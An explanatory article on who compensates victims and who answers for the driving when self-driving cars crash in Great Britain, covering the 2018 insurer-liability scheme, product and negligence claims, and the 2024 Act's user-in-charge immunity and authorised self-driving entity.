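# Liability for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain: the insurer's duty to pay and the authorised self-driving entity

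## Why a crash without a driver leaves the victim with nobody easy to sue

In Great Britain, two Acts of Parliament determine who pays and who is held responsible when a car that is driving itself injures someone. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (the 2018 Act) makes the vehicle's insurer pay the victim directly. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) followed a January 2022 report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission (together, the Law Commissions), independent bodies that recommend changes to the law. Under the 2024 Act, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and a registered company answers to a regulator for it instead. Both Acts depart from an older system that assumes a human driver. The case for them starts with the victim, who under that system has nobody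 easy to sue when no human was driving.

### The claim against a driver

A pedestrian knocked down by a careless driver can sue in negligence. This is the branch of tort law (the law of civil wrongs, called delict in Scotland) that makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Every road user owes that care to the others. An insurer normally pays the compensation, because Parliament has required third-party motor insurance since the Road Traffic Act 1930, and the victim can sue the insurer directly. If the driver was uninsured, or drove off and cannot be traced, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays from a fund financed by the motor insurance industry.

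The rule did not have to depend on fault. Phillip Morgan points out in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that the English courts applied strict liability, which does not require anyone to have been careless, to steam rollers and traction engines. Their owners were businesses that could spread a loss. The first motorists were leisured private people who feared personal ruin and had a lobby, and they got a rule based on fault.

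Once insurers were paying, judges greatly weakened the rule that a driver is liable only if at fault. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent motorist, which a learner cannot meet. James Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, thinks that case matters less than what the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah called the "stretching" of the law: judges demand far more care from all motorists than most of them take, which comes close to imposing liability without fault. They do this partly out of sympathy for the injured and partly because they know an insurer will pay.

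A victim with no evidence of fault still loses, but evidence usually costs little to obtain. Insurers settle most claims by rough rules of thumb, or under "knock for knock" agreements, by which each insurer bears its own customer's loss regardless of blame. The few cases that go to trial are mostly heard in the County Court, where advocates cross-examine the people who were there and the judge treats careless driving as a matter of common sense, typically without expert witnesses. This makes it affordable to sue over a bent bicycle and a broken wrist, but it depends on having a driver to cross-examine.

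### What an employer answers for

If the driver was at work, the victim has a second defendant. Under the doctrine of vicarious liability, one person, usually an employer, pays for a wrong that another committed, even though the first was not at fault. English courts apply two tests. First, the wrongdoer must be the defendant's employee or be in a relationship akin to employment, which excludes a genuinely independent contractor. Second, the wrong must be so closely connected with the acts the defendant authorised that a court can fairly treat it as done in the course of that employment. A bus driver who runs a red light on her route satisfies both tests. If she punches a neighbour on her day off, she satisfies only the first, so the bus company is not liable.

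Both tests require a wrong and a person who committed it. If the bus driver drove faultlessly, her employer is not liable under this doctrine, however badly the passenger fell. A car cannot commit a tort, because it is property and only human beings and legal persons such as companies can commit torts. When property does damage, courts look to the people associated with it. If a self-driving car runs the red light, it does something that would be negligent in a human driver, but nobody at the wheel has been negligent, so the company that owns the car has no employee's wrong to pay for.

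In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the master of the rolls (the senior civil judge of England and Wales), published a 130-page legal statement on AI in general. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals with harm that nobody intended. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Tom Whittaker, who belonged to the project's expert group, summarises its conclusion: an AI is not a legal person, so no one can be vicariously liable for what it does or fails to do, though an employer can be liable for a human employee who acts wrongfully while using it. Some academics want Parliament to extend vicarious liability to machines, but the statement describes current law. It does not bind the courts, though they will probably find it persuasive.

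Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the drafters kept this analysis from their consultation draft and added a passage on non-delegable duties. Someone who owes a non-delegable duty remains responsible for its performance whoever, or whatever, does the work. Hospitals owe one to their patients, and employers must provide their workers with a safe system of work. If an AI causes the harm that the hospital or employer had to prevent, the drafters think the hospital or employer is likely to be liable, even if using the AI was not negligent. This probably does little for a pedestrian, who has no prior relationship with the firm whose car hits him, as a patient has with a hospital or a worker with an employer.

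### London's robotaxis, with the driver and without

On 3 September 2026 Uber began to offer rides in London in cars that use driving software from the British company Wayve. Reuters' *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (2026) put the fleet at fewer than 20 cars. A customer who orders an ordinary Uber may get one of them, a Ford Mustang Mach-E, at no extra cost, with a licensed operator aboard to monitor it. The operator is legally required because Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human in the driver's seat, The Next Web reported. A separate permit scheme has allowed driverless trials since 15 May, but at the time of that report no operator had completed its first stage in London.

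Suppose one of these cars turns across a cyclist's path and breaks her wrist. If the person in the driver's seat was reading a text message, or saw the bicycle and did nothing, the cyclist can sue that person for negligent supervision. If the supervisor is an employee, or in a relationship similar to employment, the employer is vicariously liable too, because the supervisor's job is to watch the car.

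The cyclist's position is already a little worse than after an ordinary taxi crash. Morgan, drawing on research into people who supervise automation, notes that someone who is only observing may not grasp the situation on the road as fully, or react as fast, as someone who is driving. If the car hands over too late for any human to respond, the supervisor has not been careless. Morgan thinks blaming him is much more objectionable than blaming a learner, because other drivers can at least meet the standard that the learner misses. In the fatal crash at Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, both the machine and its supervisor failed. An Uber test car repeatedly misclassified a woman pushing her bicycle, and its software registered an imminent collision only immediately before the impact. The safety driver, whom investigators found to have been looking at her phone, did not step in.

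Uber and Wayve intend to remove the supervisor from the London car at some point. Waymo (2025), the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced that it planned to offer Londoners rides with no human behind the wheel in 2026, but in September it was still testing there without passengers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). If nobody is driving, the cyclist cannot sue a careless driver or that driver's employer. A passenger might still have a claim under her contract with the ride company, but the cyclist has no contract with anyone and would have to claim against the people who built the car or those who run it.

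### Negligence claims against makers and programmers

Some of those people owe her a duty of care. Manufacturers have owed one to the people their goods may injure since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), and the courts have placed similar duties on designers, repairers and distributors. Morgan expects programmers, developers and those responsible for training data to owe a duty too, and he thinks a firm running a commercial fleet will have to maintain and monitor it with care. If the fleet operator skipped a brake inspection, the cyclist has a decent case.

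The victim usually will not know who did what. One company built the car, another wrote the driving software and a third took the booking. Suppliers of components, training data and updates may also be involved, as may the operators of any road systems or other vehicles that exchange information with the car. Once she has picked a defendant, she must show that it fell below the standard of an ordinarily competent firm in its line of work. The evidence is hard to get and harder to understand, and a system that keeps learning after delivery can start to behave badly even if its designers were not careless.

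The victim must also prove causation. A court ordinarily asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's breach of duty. With a machine-learning system, answering this may require forensic analysis of the car's logs and simulations of the crash. The defendant may argue that a later event broke the chain of causation, such as a hacker's attack or odd road conditions from which the car learned a wrong response. Under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer carelessness from the accident alone, but only if the thing that did the damage was under the defendant's sole management and control. A car that depends on several companies' systems often won't meet that condition.

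Morgan's last obstacle is foreseeability. A defendant is liable only for a kind of damage that was reasonably foreseeable at the time of the breach, and complex systems may do things that nobody foresaw. This worry seems overstated for cars. Only the kind of damage has to be foreseeable, not the precise error that causes it, and almost anyone can foresee that a badly designed driving system will run into people.

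The taskforce's drafters are more hopeful about negligence than Morgan is. They see no conceptual reason why it cannot apply to AI. Whittaker reports their view that the developer of a narrowly targeted application, which would include driving software, is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while the developer of a general-purpose model mostly is not. They also offer two ways to establish causation when the "but for" test is not met. Where several parties have each breached a duty of care and together caused a single harm, it may be enough that one party's breach "materially contributed" to the damage. In the *Fairchild* line of cases, which concerned workers with the asbestos cancer mesothelioma, the courts accepted proof that a defendant had materially increased the risk.

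Both doctrines help a claimant only after she has shown that somebody was careless. According to the Law Gazette, Matthew Lavy KC, who led the drafting, acknowledged at the launch that harm can result even when deploying the AI was reasonable. He also argued that in most real examples the cause of the harm is a person's decision to use AI, or not to use it. That may be true in an office, but when a company runs a fleet with official permission and a good safety record, it will be hard to persuade a judge that sending the cars out was negligent.

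### Claims for a defective product

Under product liability, a maker or importer is liable for harm that a defective product causes, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. In Britain this liability rests mainly on Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. In theory, this suits the cyclist well.

The victim's first difficulty is the definition of a product, which is "any goods or electricity". A car counts as goods, but software by itself probably does not. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce's drafters think the strict liability regime is probably relevant to AI only where the AI forms part of a physical product. That covers a car whose driving system was installed at the factory. It is much less clear that it covers a later over-the-air update, and the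 fault may lie in the update.

The product must also be defective, meaning that its safety is not "such as persons generally are entitled to expect". For a self-driving car, people might be entitled to expect the standard of a careful human driver, or something better. Morgan adds that it is unclear whether a self-learning system's unpredictable deviations would count as defects at all.

The producer has a defence if the defect was not there when it supplied the product, so the Act is poorly suited to a car that was safe on the day of sale and became dangerous through later updates, its own learning or data from somebody else's system. Even if the defect was there from the start, the producer escapes liability by showing that, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, nobody making such products could have been expected to discover it. The courts read this defence narrowly,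 but Morgan fears that it will fit machine learning rather well, because some faults may be undiscoverable until the car crashes.

If a cyclist's claim is worth £4,000 and a human was driving, the insurers would probably settle it on a couple of witness statements. Against a manufacturer, she needs an expert to find the defect, connect it with the crash and answer the argument about the state of knowledge, and the fees could easily exceed what she hopes to win. Victims of ordinary crashes can already sue over bad brakes or bad design, but Morgan observes that they don't, because blaming the driver is much simpler. The compulsory motor insurance regime also does not extend to these claims against manufacturers. Even a claimant who can afford the fees loses if no firm was careless and the car was not legally defective, including where a human who drove the same way would have had to pay.

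The Law Commission of England and Wales is now reviewing the 1987 Act. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describe the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", in part because of technologies such as AI. The consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists provisional proposals that would bring software and AI systems within the definition of a product, treat a download as a supply, and clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. Where proof is exceptionally difficult, a court would also presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

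That would remove the argument over whether an update counts as goods, and the presumption could matter a great deal in a case about an opaque driving system. But the Commission proposes to keep the existing defences, adapted for digital products, so some version of the state-of-knowledge defence would survive. It expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Even then, the cyclist with the £4,000 claim would be suing a manufacturer, and would first have to persuade a court that her difficulties of proof were exceptional.

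## What the insurer must pay under the 2018 Act

Under section 2(1) of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that a programmer was careless or that the car was defective. Goudkamp points out that this liability is strict, although the section does not use the word, because nothing in the wording depends on fault. The section came into force on 21 April 2021.

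### The conditions in section 2(1)

For the insurer to be liable, there must first be an accident. The Act does not define the word, except to include a chain of causally related accidents. Goudkamp imagines a car programmed to run down a pedestrian when the only alternative is to endanger its own passengers, and thinks it debatable whether the pedestrian's injury would be accidental. Morgan raises the same doubt about a car that a hacker uses as a weapon. He thinks the section may cover deliberate harm if judges read "accident" as they do for ordinary vehicles. Judges would have good reason to read it that way, since a pedestrian is even less likely to get compensation from a hacker than from a software company.

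The vehicle must have caused the accident, but under section 8 it need only have done so in part. If a self-driving car and a badly driven van collide and hit the cyclist, she can claim her whole loss from the car's insurer. Morgan expects courts to apply the "but for" test here, which is narrower than the compulsory motor insurance formula, which extends to harm "arising out of" a vehicle's use.

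The vehicle must also be on a list kept by the Secretary of State for Transport. Goudkamp reads the list as deciding whether a car counts, even if the list includes a car by mistake or omits one that drives itself well. The government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed no vehicles in May 2026, so no crash up to then can have triggered section 2. The first listings should come with the government's pilot scheme for vehicles without a human driver, because a vehicle must be on the list to take part, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* (2026).

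The car must have been "driving itself" at the time of the accident. Section 8 defines this as operating in a mode in which no individual is controlling the vehicle and it "does not need to be monitored". Because the definition depends on whether monitoring is needed, a passenger who watches the road anyway does not lose her claim. Goudkamp thinks a car left in a dangerous position falls outside the definition even if it parked itself, because a parked car is not operating. Morgan similarly doubts that the definition covers a car standing in traffic with its engine off when another vehicle shunts it into the one in front.

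Lawyers disagree about whether the 2018 Act covers cars that can drive themselves but may prompt a human to take over. The engineering body SAE International classes these as Level 3 on its automation scale of 0 to 5. A minister told the House of Lords in 2018 that the Act did not apply to them, and Morgan agrees because he thinks they need monitoring. But being ready to respond to a prompt is different from watching the road. If the user may safely read a book until the car alerts him, the car seems to meet the statutory test.

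The accident must happen on a road or other public place in Great Britain. Courts will probably interpret that phrase as they do in the older law on compulsory insurance. Finally, the vehicle must be insured under a policy that meets the requirements of the Road Traffic Act 1988.

### What counts as damage

"Damage" means death, personal injury and most damage to property. The insurer does not have to pay under section 2 for the automated vehicle itself, for goods that it or its trailer is carrying for hire or reward, or for property in the insured person's custody or control, such as a laptop on the back seat. Nor does it have to pay for purely financial loss, such as a shop's lost takings when the wreck blocks its street.

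The Act limits property claims from any one accident to the amount set in the compulsory insurance rules. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act 1988 raised this limit from £1 million to £1.2 million at the end of 2016. There is no limit for death or injury. If the victim dies, section 6 treats the insurer as though its own wrongful act had caused the death, so the relatives can claim as they could against a negligent driver.

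The insurer cannot use the policy to exclude or reduce this liability, with one exception for software. The victim normally has three years to sue. For an injury, the three years may start after the accident, once she knows that the injury was significant, that a vehicle driving itself caused it, and who the insurer is. The owner of damaged property also has three years, rather than the six allowed in an ordinary negligence case.

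### Uninsured and untraced vehicles

Section 2(2) makes the vehicle's owner liable in place of an insurer only if the vehicle is uninsured and the duty to insure does not apply to it, either because it belongs to an exempt public body or because it is in the public service of the Crown. For example, an exempt council that runs an uninsured self-driving minibus pays the victims of an accident itself. Goudkamp and Morgan both omit the exemption condition and describe the owner of any uninsured vehicle as liable.

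The mistake matters to a pedestrian hit by a private car whose owner has let the policy lapse. She has no insurer to claim against under section 2(1), and section 2(2) does not make the owner liable. After an ordinary crash she would turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry's fund of last resort. However, the Bureau's *MIB Uninsured Agreement* (2015) covers liabilities that the law requires motor insurance to cover. If nobody is liable to the pedestrian, the Bureau may not have to pay. She would have to show that somebody was negligent, perhaps the owner for sending out a car he knew was faulty, or sue the manufacturer.

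An MP feared that people injured by self-driving vehicles would struggle to claim compensation. Browne (2024), then a transport minister, replied that the 2018 Act ensured prompt compensation by extending compulsory insurance to these vehicles. That is a fair description if the owner has insured the vehicle as the law requires. Goudkamp and Morgan found no arrangement with the Bureau for uninsured automated vehicles, though the government and the Bureau had discussed one.

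Cases in which the car drives off are harder still. The Motor Insurers' Bureau's *MIB Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017) was written for drivers who can't be found. Morgan asks which rules should apply when nobody knows whether the missing vehicle was automated or, if it was, whether it was driving itself.

### The changes waiting in the 2024 Act

Schedule 2, paragraph 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* changes these conditions and abolishes the list. Section 2 will apply instead to vehicles that the Secretary of State has authorised as able to drive themselves safely and legally. An authorised vehicle will be "driving itself" if it is travelling with an authorised automation feature engaged.

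Under the new definition, a court should only have to decide after a crash whether a particular feature was on, not whether the car needed monitoring. Each authorisation must specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged. The definition also settles the argument about Level 3, because the Secretary of State can authorise features that require someone in the car to respond to a demand to take over.

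Some victims may lose their claim because of the change to the insurance condition. At present the vehicle must be insured, but under the new wording it must be "being used by an insured person", meaning someone whose own use of it is covered by a policy. Suppose a teenager takes his mother's car without permission and lets it drive him into town, and her policy does not cover him. A pedestrian hit on the way can now argue that the car had a policy, but that argument appears to fail under the new wording. The *Road Traffic Act 1988* requires an insurer to pay many judgments against people its policy does not cover, but the pedestrian would first need a judgment against the teenager, who may not have been negligent.

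These amendments were not in force in the summer of 2026, and the 2018 wording applies until they are. They depend on Part 1 of the 2024 Act, and the official text, up to date to 11 June, still marked all of that Part as prospective. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* lists the provisions that took effect on 15 May, which are mostly about permits for passenger services and do not include Schedule 2. In late July Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) described much of the framework as still dependent on secondary legislation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer give the second half of 2027 as the target for full implementation.

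### Four crashes

If a listed and insured car hits a pedestrian on a crossing while driving itself, the insurer must pay her, even if nobody discovers why the car failed to stop. Her only real difficulty is proving that the car was driving itself, since the 2018 Act does not require the car to record this. But she can argue in the alternative that the human was driving. In that case, hitting her was almost certainly negligent, and the same insurer must pay because a single policy must cover both the person and the vehicle. Arguing that the human was driving therefore helps the insurer only if a careful driver might also have hit her.

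A driver who crashes an ordinary car by his own mistake cannot claim on his third-party cover for his own injuries. But if the car was driving itself when it crashed, its insurer must compensate the person in the driving seat, because section 2(1) protects "an insured person or any other person". This gives the insurer a strong reason to argue that that person had already taken over, and Morgan expects some of these disputes to depend on the vehicle's data.

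Under section 3(2), the person in charge of the car has no claim if the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car begin to drive itself "when it was not appropriate to do so". An owner who switches on a motorway system in a snowbound village might lose the whole claim this way. If the software was partly to blame, the exception does not apply, and the damages are at most reduced. The exception also covers only the decision to let the car begin driving itself, so it does not apply to someone who started the system properly and later ignored a request to take over. Passengers keep their claims in any case.

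The scheme does not cover a car that still needs monitoring. Wayve (2026) describes its London rides with Uber as supervised, so a cyclist hit by one of those cars has no claim under section 2. Goudkamp imagines a defect causing such a car to hit a pedestrian, although the human was watching properly and could not have prevented it. The pedestrian would have no claim against the insurer under the 2018 Act or against the blameless human, and could sue only the maker. Goudkamp finds it difficult to see the sense in this. Some of these victims would probably win in negligence anyway, but only because a court had wrongly blamed the supervisor. The 2024 Act does not close this gap, since section 1 of that Act excludes a car that someone is monitoring "with a view to immediate intervention".

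In the last crash, the owner had ignored a safety-critical software update. Section 4 defines an update as safety-critical if the vehicle would be unsafe to use without it. If the crash is a direct result of his failure to install the update, and he knew or ought reasonably to have known that it was safety-critical, his policy may exclude or limit payment for his own injuries. The insurer must still pay the injured pedestrian, but it can then recover that money from him to the extent that the policy provides. Similar rules apply to software alterations that the policy prohibits. However, an insured person who is not the policyholder, such as a spouse, is affected only if she knew that the policy prohibited the alterations.

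Morgan thinks the rule on updates is too harsh because it treats an owner who deliberately blocks the signal like one whose garage is in a hilly area with poor reception. The "ought reasonably" test may also be hardest on people with mental or developmental disabilities, who stand to gain a lot from these cars. He would prefer to reduce the owner's damages in proportion to the owner's fault. However, the present rule covers only updates the car needs to be safe, and it applies only if the insurer has written it into the policy.

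### When the victim was careless too

If a pedestrian steps into the road while looking at her phone and is hit by a car, the court normally reduces her damages under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945 to reflect her share of responsibility. That Act applies only when the defendant was also at fault, and the insurer of a self-driving car has done nothing wrong. Section 6(3) of the 2018 Act therefore treats the vehicle's behaviour as the insurer's fault, so the reduction can still apply.

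Section 3(1) sets the reduction for the victim's contributory negligence at whatever would apply if she had claimed against "a person other than the insurer or vehicle owner". It does not identify this person, and there may be nobody who fits. Goudkamp suggests that the court should perhaps imagine a human motorist who drove exactly as the car did, while Morgan thinks it might imagine a claim over a defective product. The two comparisons could produce different reductions, and neither works well if the car drove perfectly, because an imaginary driver who did nothing wrong would owe the victim nothing. Morgan also worries that comparing the car's conduct with the victim's will bring human standards of driving back into a scheme meant to do without them.

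Goudkamp calls these provisions "nothing short of an embarrassment". He would have preferred Parliament to abolish the defence for these claims, or to set the reduction only by how far the victim fell short of reasonable care. The Law Commissions accepted in 2022 that the provisions were complex, but said reform was not "a priority at this stage" because nobody had experience of applying the Act. That reason will no longer hold once the first disputed claim reaches a court. Morgan adds that most insurers had thought the section good enough. Insurers will probably settle these claims by treating the car as a human driver and using the percentages they already know.

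### What the insurer can recover

In an invented example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, whose injuries cost her £400,000 in lost earnings, care and other losses. She was 25% to blame, so the insurer owes her 75% of that sum, or £300,000.

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed that sum, section 5 puts anyone else who was liable to the pedestrian for the accident "under the same liability" to the insurer. The insurer takes over her claim, including the weaknesses that such claims have against makers. If the maker owed her £300,000 for a defective car, the insurer can recover all of it. If the maker owed her only £200,000, the insurer can recover that and bears the other £100,000. If the car was not defective and nobody at the maker was careless, the maker owed her nothing and the insurer bears the whole £300,000.

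The insurer cannot profit from its claim against the maker. If it had settled with her for £260,000 and then recovered £300,000 from the maker, it would have to pass the extra £40,000 on to her. She and the insurer together cannot recover more from the maker than the maker owed her. The insurer has two years from the settlement to sue, and section 6 prevents it from also claiming under the general law by which people liable for the same damage share the cost.

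The insurer may also be able to claim against people other than the maker. In the collision with the van, it could claim against the van's driver, who will usually have his own insurer. Goudkamp suspects that most recovery claims will be of this kind. A claim against the person in charge of the self-driving car may be pointless, because the same insurer might have to pay it.

### Favouring the victims of automated cars

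Goudkamp and Morgan both object that the 2018 Act treats people injured by automated cars better than people injured by human drivers. If a child runs into the road and a careful human driver cannot stop in time, the child gets nothing from the driver. If a self-driving car hits the child in the same circumstances, its insurer may have to pay. Which kind of car hits the child is a matter of luck, and Goudkamp asks why compensation should depend on that rather than, for example, on whether the injured person can cope without the money.

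The 2018 Act may also help bystanders. A stranger who suffers psychiatric harm from seeing a fatal crash cannot normally sue the driver, because the courts require a close tie of love and affection with the victim. The Act covers personal injury without stating any such condition, though a court might interpret the Act as keeping the old limits.

Morgan also objects that tort law should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that is exactly as dangerous as the old one. If insurers of automated cars must pay for blameless accidents and insurers of human drivers need not, an automated car costs more to insure for the same level of risk.

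One reply is that the unfairness will fade as automated cars replace the others. Goudkamp accepts this but expects it to take decades. Morgan suggests that policymakers might also favour generous treatment because the public has to accept these cars, and he mentions people in San Francisco who have deliberately disrupted driverless taxis. A better defence is that equal treatment would be expensive to administer. To apply the same fault-based rule to both children, a court would have to decide how a reasonable machine drives and whether this one met that standard. That would bring back the experts and fees that the Act was meant to spare the victim.

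That defence explains why the victims of automated cars need strict liability, but not why the victims of human drivers should go without it. Morgan suggests it may be time to apply strict liability to both. Goudkamp also asks why Parliament should have stopped at automated vehicles, though he admits that legislating for all motor accidents is much harder and that few legislatures have attempted it.

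## Who answers for how the car drives under the 2024 Act

When a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the police can prosecute the driver, regardless of who compensates the cyclist. The 2018 Act deals only with compensation. The 2024 Act sets out who is responsible for running the red light if the car was driving itself.

### What the Law Commissions recommended

In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission recommended a firm legal distinction between driver assistance, which leaves the human responsible for the driving, and self-driving, which does not. Their main reason was the "problem of passivity": people struggle to stay alert when they only watch over a task. The Commissions thought it wrong to hold people in that position accountable for failing to notice a hazard.

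The Commissions also rejected compromises from abroad. Under German law, users of self-driving cars are expected to respond to "obvious circumstances", and under French law, to emergency vehicles. The Commissions argued that a user may have a hearing impairment or be playing loud music, and that even attentive drivers often fail to control a car after a tyre bursts. Under their scheme, the user must respond only to a clear and timely demand from the car to take over.

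The Commissions also wanted regulation to replace prosecution for the driving itself. If a self-driving car did something that would be criminal in a human driver, a regulator would take it up with the company behind the car, find out what had gone wrong and choose a suitable sanction. They expected this to improve safety more than prosecutions would. But a death that would send a human driver to prison may lead to no prosecution, and some of the people they consulted warned that the public wants bad driving punished. The Commissions still wanted companies that mislead the regulator about safety, and the managers involved, to face prosecution.

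The Act adopts most of the Commissions' recommendations, but where they would have left the safety standard to ministers, Parliament set a minimum. The Commissions also wanted a regulator with its own statutory duties to supervise cars already on the road. Under the Act, the Secretary of State both authorises the cars and supervises them on the road, and so may have to decide whether a car that the same department approved was unsafe from the start. Separate agencies may still do the two jobs in practice, as the Commissions expected.

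### The test a car must pass

Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the self-driving test if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law, so an authorised car might still sometimes run a red light or hit someone.

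A car passes the test only for particular places and conditions. The Secretary of State might authorise one feature for motorways in daylight and another for car parks. The authorisation must specify, for each feature, whether someone in the car must be able to take over.

Section 2 requires the Secretary of State to publish the principles for judging whether a car is safe enough. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that the roads are safer with these cars than without them. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the draft principles, proposes a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers and no higher. That is still above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard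 was too low for a machine. The government replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, that a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard as the one proposed, and that asking for more would delay cars that could prevent injuries.

The chosen standard is not easy to measure either. The draft breaks it down into controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The government believes cars that do these things will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a car could pass tests of these skills and still fail in ways no human would.

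The government's best evidence is about crashes rather than driving behaviour. It cites Waymo's research on 56.7 million miles driven in the United States with nobody behind the wheel, which found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. However, the government treats this as a comparison with average human drivers, a lower standard than the careful drivers in the Act. Once cars are authorised, section 38 requires a yearly report on how they perform on British roads, which should provide better evidence.

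### The user, the company and the operator

Section 46 defines the user-in-charge as an individual who is in an authorised vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it because a feature that requires a user-in-charge is engaged. A driver becomes the user-in-charge by switching the feature on and becomes the driver again by taking control. Someone watching from a remote control room cannot be a user-in-charge.

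Section 6 requires every authorised vehicle to have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE) at all times. The ASDE has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to satisfy the self-driving test. It must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do the job. The Law Commissions expected the ASDE to be the manufacturer, the software developer or a partnership of the two, with enough money to organise a recall. A public register will name the ASDE, so the regulator will know which company is responsible, whereas an injured cyclist may not know which of several companies to pursue.

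If the vehicle does not need anyone on board who can take over, section 12 also provides for a licensed no-user-in-charge operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Its staff need not watch the road, but they must respond if the car breaks down, crashes or alerts them to something it cannot handle. The Commissions warned that operators will need enough staff for days when many cars need help at once, citing the flash floods and motorway protests of 2021. The same company can be both ASDE and operator.

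Section 53 makes it an offence to use a car on the road with nobody in position to control it, unless a suitable authorised feature is engaged and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

### The immunity and its limits

Section 47 gives the user-in-charge immunity from any offence arising from how the car is driven, including speeding and causing death by dangerous driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (Department for Transport, 2024) point out that many traffic offences are strict liability offences, so without the immunity a court could convict a user who had done nothing wrong.

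The immunity can also cover the moments after a handover. Suppose the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street, and the user takes over but cannot avoid a collision. The user commits no offence if they drove as well as a careful and competent driver could have from that point.

For other purposes, section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver. He must have a licence, be fit to drive and not use a hand-held phone. If he is drunk, he therefore commits an offence even when the car is driving itself well. Under section 48, the user-in-charge is also responsible for unpaid tolls, and for illegal parking if he gets out and leaves the car where it stopped.

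A user-in-charge who is reading a book when the car runs a red light commits no offence. But he has to prove that he was the user-in-charge at the time, which means proving that the self-driving feature was engaged. If he cannot, the court will treat him as an ordinary driver.

### When the user ignores a demand to take over

Suppose a car on a motorway meets a flood it cannot handle and issues a transition demand. Section 7 requires rules designed to ensure that all lawful users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand and have enough time to take control. Nobody is sure how much time they need, but the Law Commissions mentioned reviews suggesting that ten seconds may be adequate. The car must drive safely and legally in the meantime, give another signal when time runs out, and deal safely with the situation if nobody has taken over. Early models will probably do this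 by slowing to a stop in the lane.

If the user ignores the demand, his immunity ends with the transition period, and the police can prosecute him for stopping in a live motorway lane. Ignoring the demand is not an offence in itself, so he commits no offence if the car parks safely and legally. He also keeps his immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the situation as its authorisation requires, for example if it swerves into another lane.

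The Commissions wanted the user to be criminally liable for anything the vehicle did after the period ended. The Act seems less severe, because under section 49 the car's behaviour does not count as the user's unless he in fact caused it. A court would presumably ask what offence a driver would commit by sitting still and letting his car stop on a motorway, and the likely answer is careless driving.

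This could be hard on a user who has just had a stroke. The Commissions recommended a specific defence of sudden illness for Scotland, where they thought general reform unlikely. The Act's provisions on the user-in-charge do not include that defence, so the user would depend on the general law, which the Commissions considered unsatisfactory.

The user's loss of immunity does not release the insurer. If the feature is still engaged when a motorcyclist runs into the back of the slowing car, the amended 2018 Act will make the insurer liable. Each authorisation will determine when a feature counts as engaged. The Commissions would have treated it as disengaged once the transition period ended, but the Act does not adopt that rule, and its structure suggests the opposite. A person is a user-in-charge only while the feature is engaged, so if it always disengaged at the end of the period, section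 48 would have little immunity left to remove.

The insurer therefore probably stays liable to the motorcyclist even though the user can be prosecuted. If an authorisation provided that the feature disengages at that point, the motorcyclist could sue the user in negligence, and the same insurer would normally pay, but the user could no longer claim for his own injuries.

### When the user tampers with the car

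An owner has no immunity if he bypasses the lock that confines a self-driving feature to motorways and lets the car drive him through a village, because he deliberately interfered with the equipment and so caused the feature to operate outside its authorised locations. The same applies if he knew that somebody else had bypassed the lock. If a software fault allowed the feature to engage in the village, he keeps his immunity.

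This exception is narrower than the one the Commissions proposed, which would have covered any deliberate interference with how the system works. An owner who disables a sensor and then uses the feature on a motorway, where it is authorised, keeps his immunity under section 48. But section 54 makes it a separate offence to use an automated vehicle when its dangerous state would have been obvious to a competent and careful user. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. In both examples the feature was engaged, so the insurer must still compensate anyone the car injures.

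### Sanctions on the company

A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" under section 44 of the Act if, while an authorised feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence or incur a penalty charge if an individual were in control. This is judged as if nothing could be proved about that individual's state of mind. Running a red light counts, because the offence does not depend on what the driver was thinking. Careless driving should count too, because courts judge it by an objective standard, but an offence that requires intention does not.

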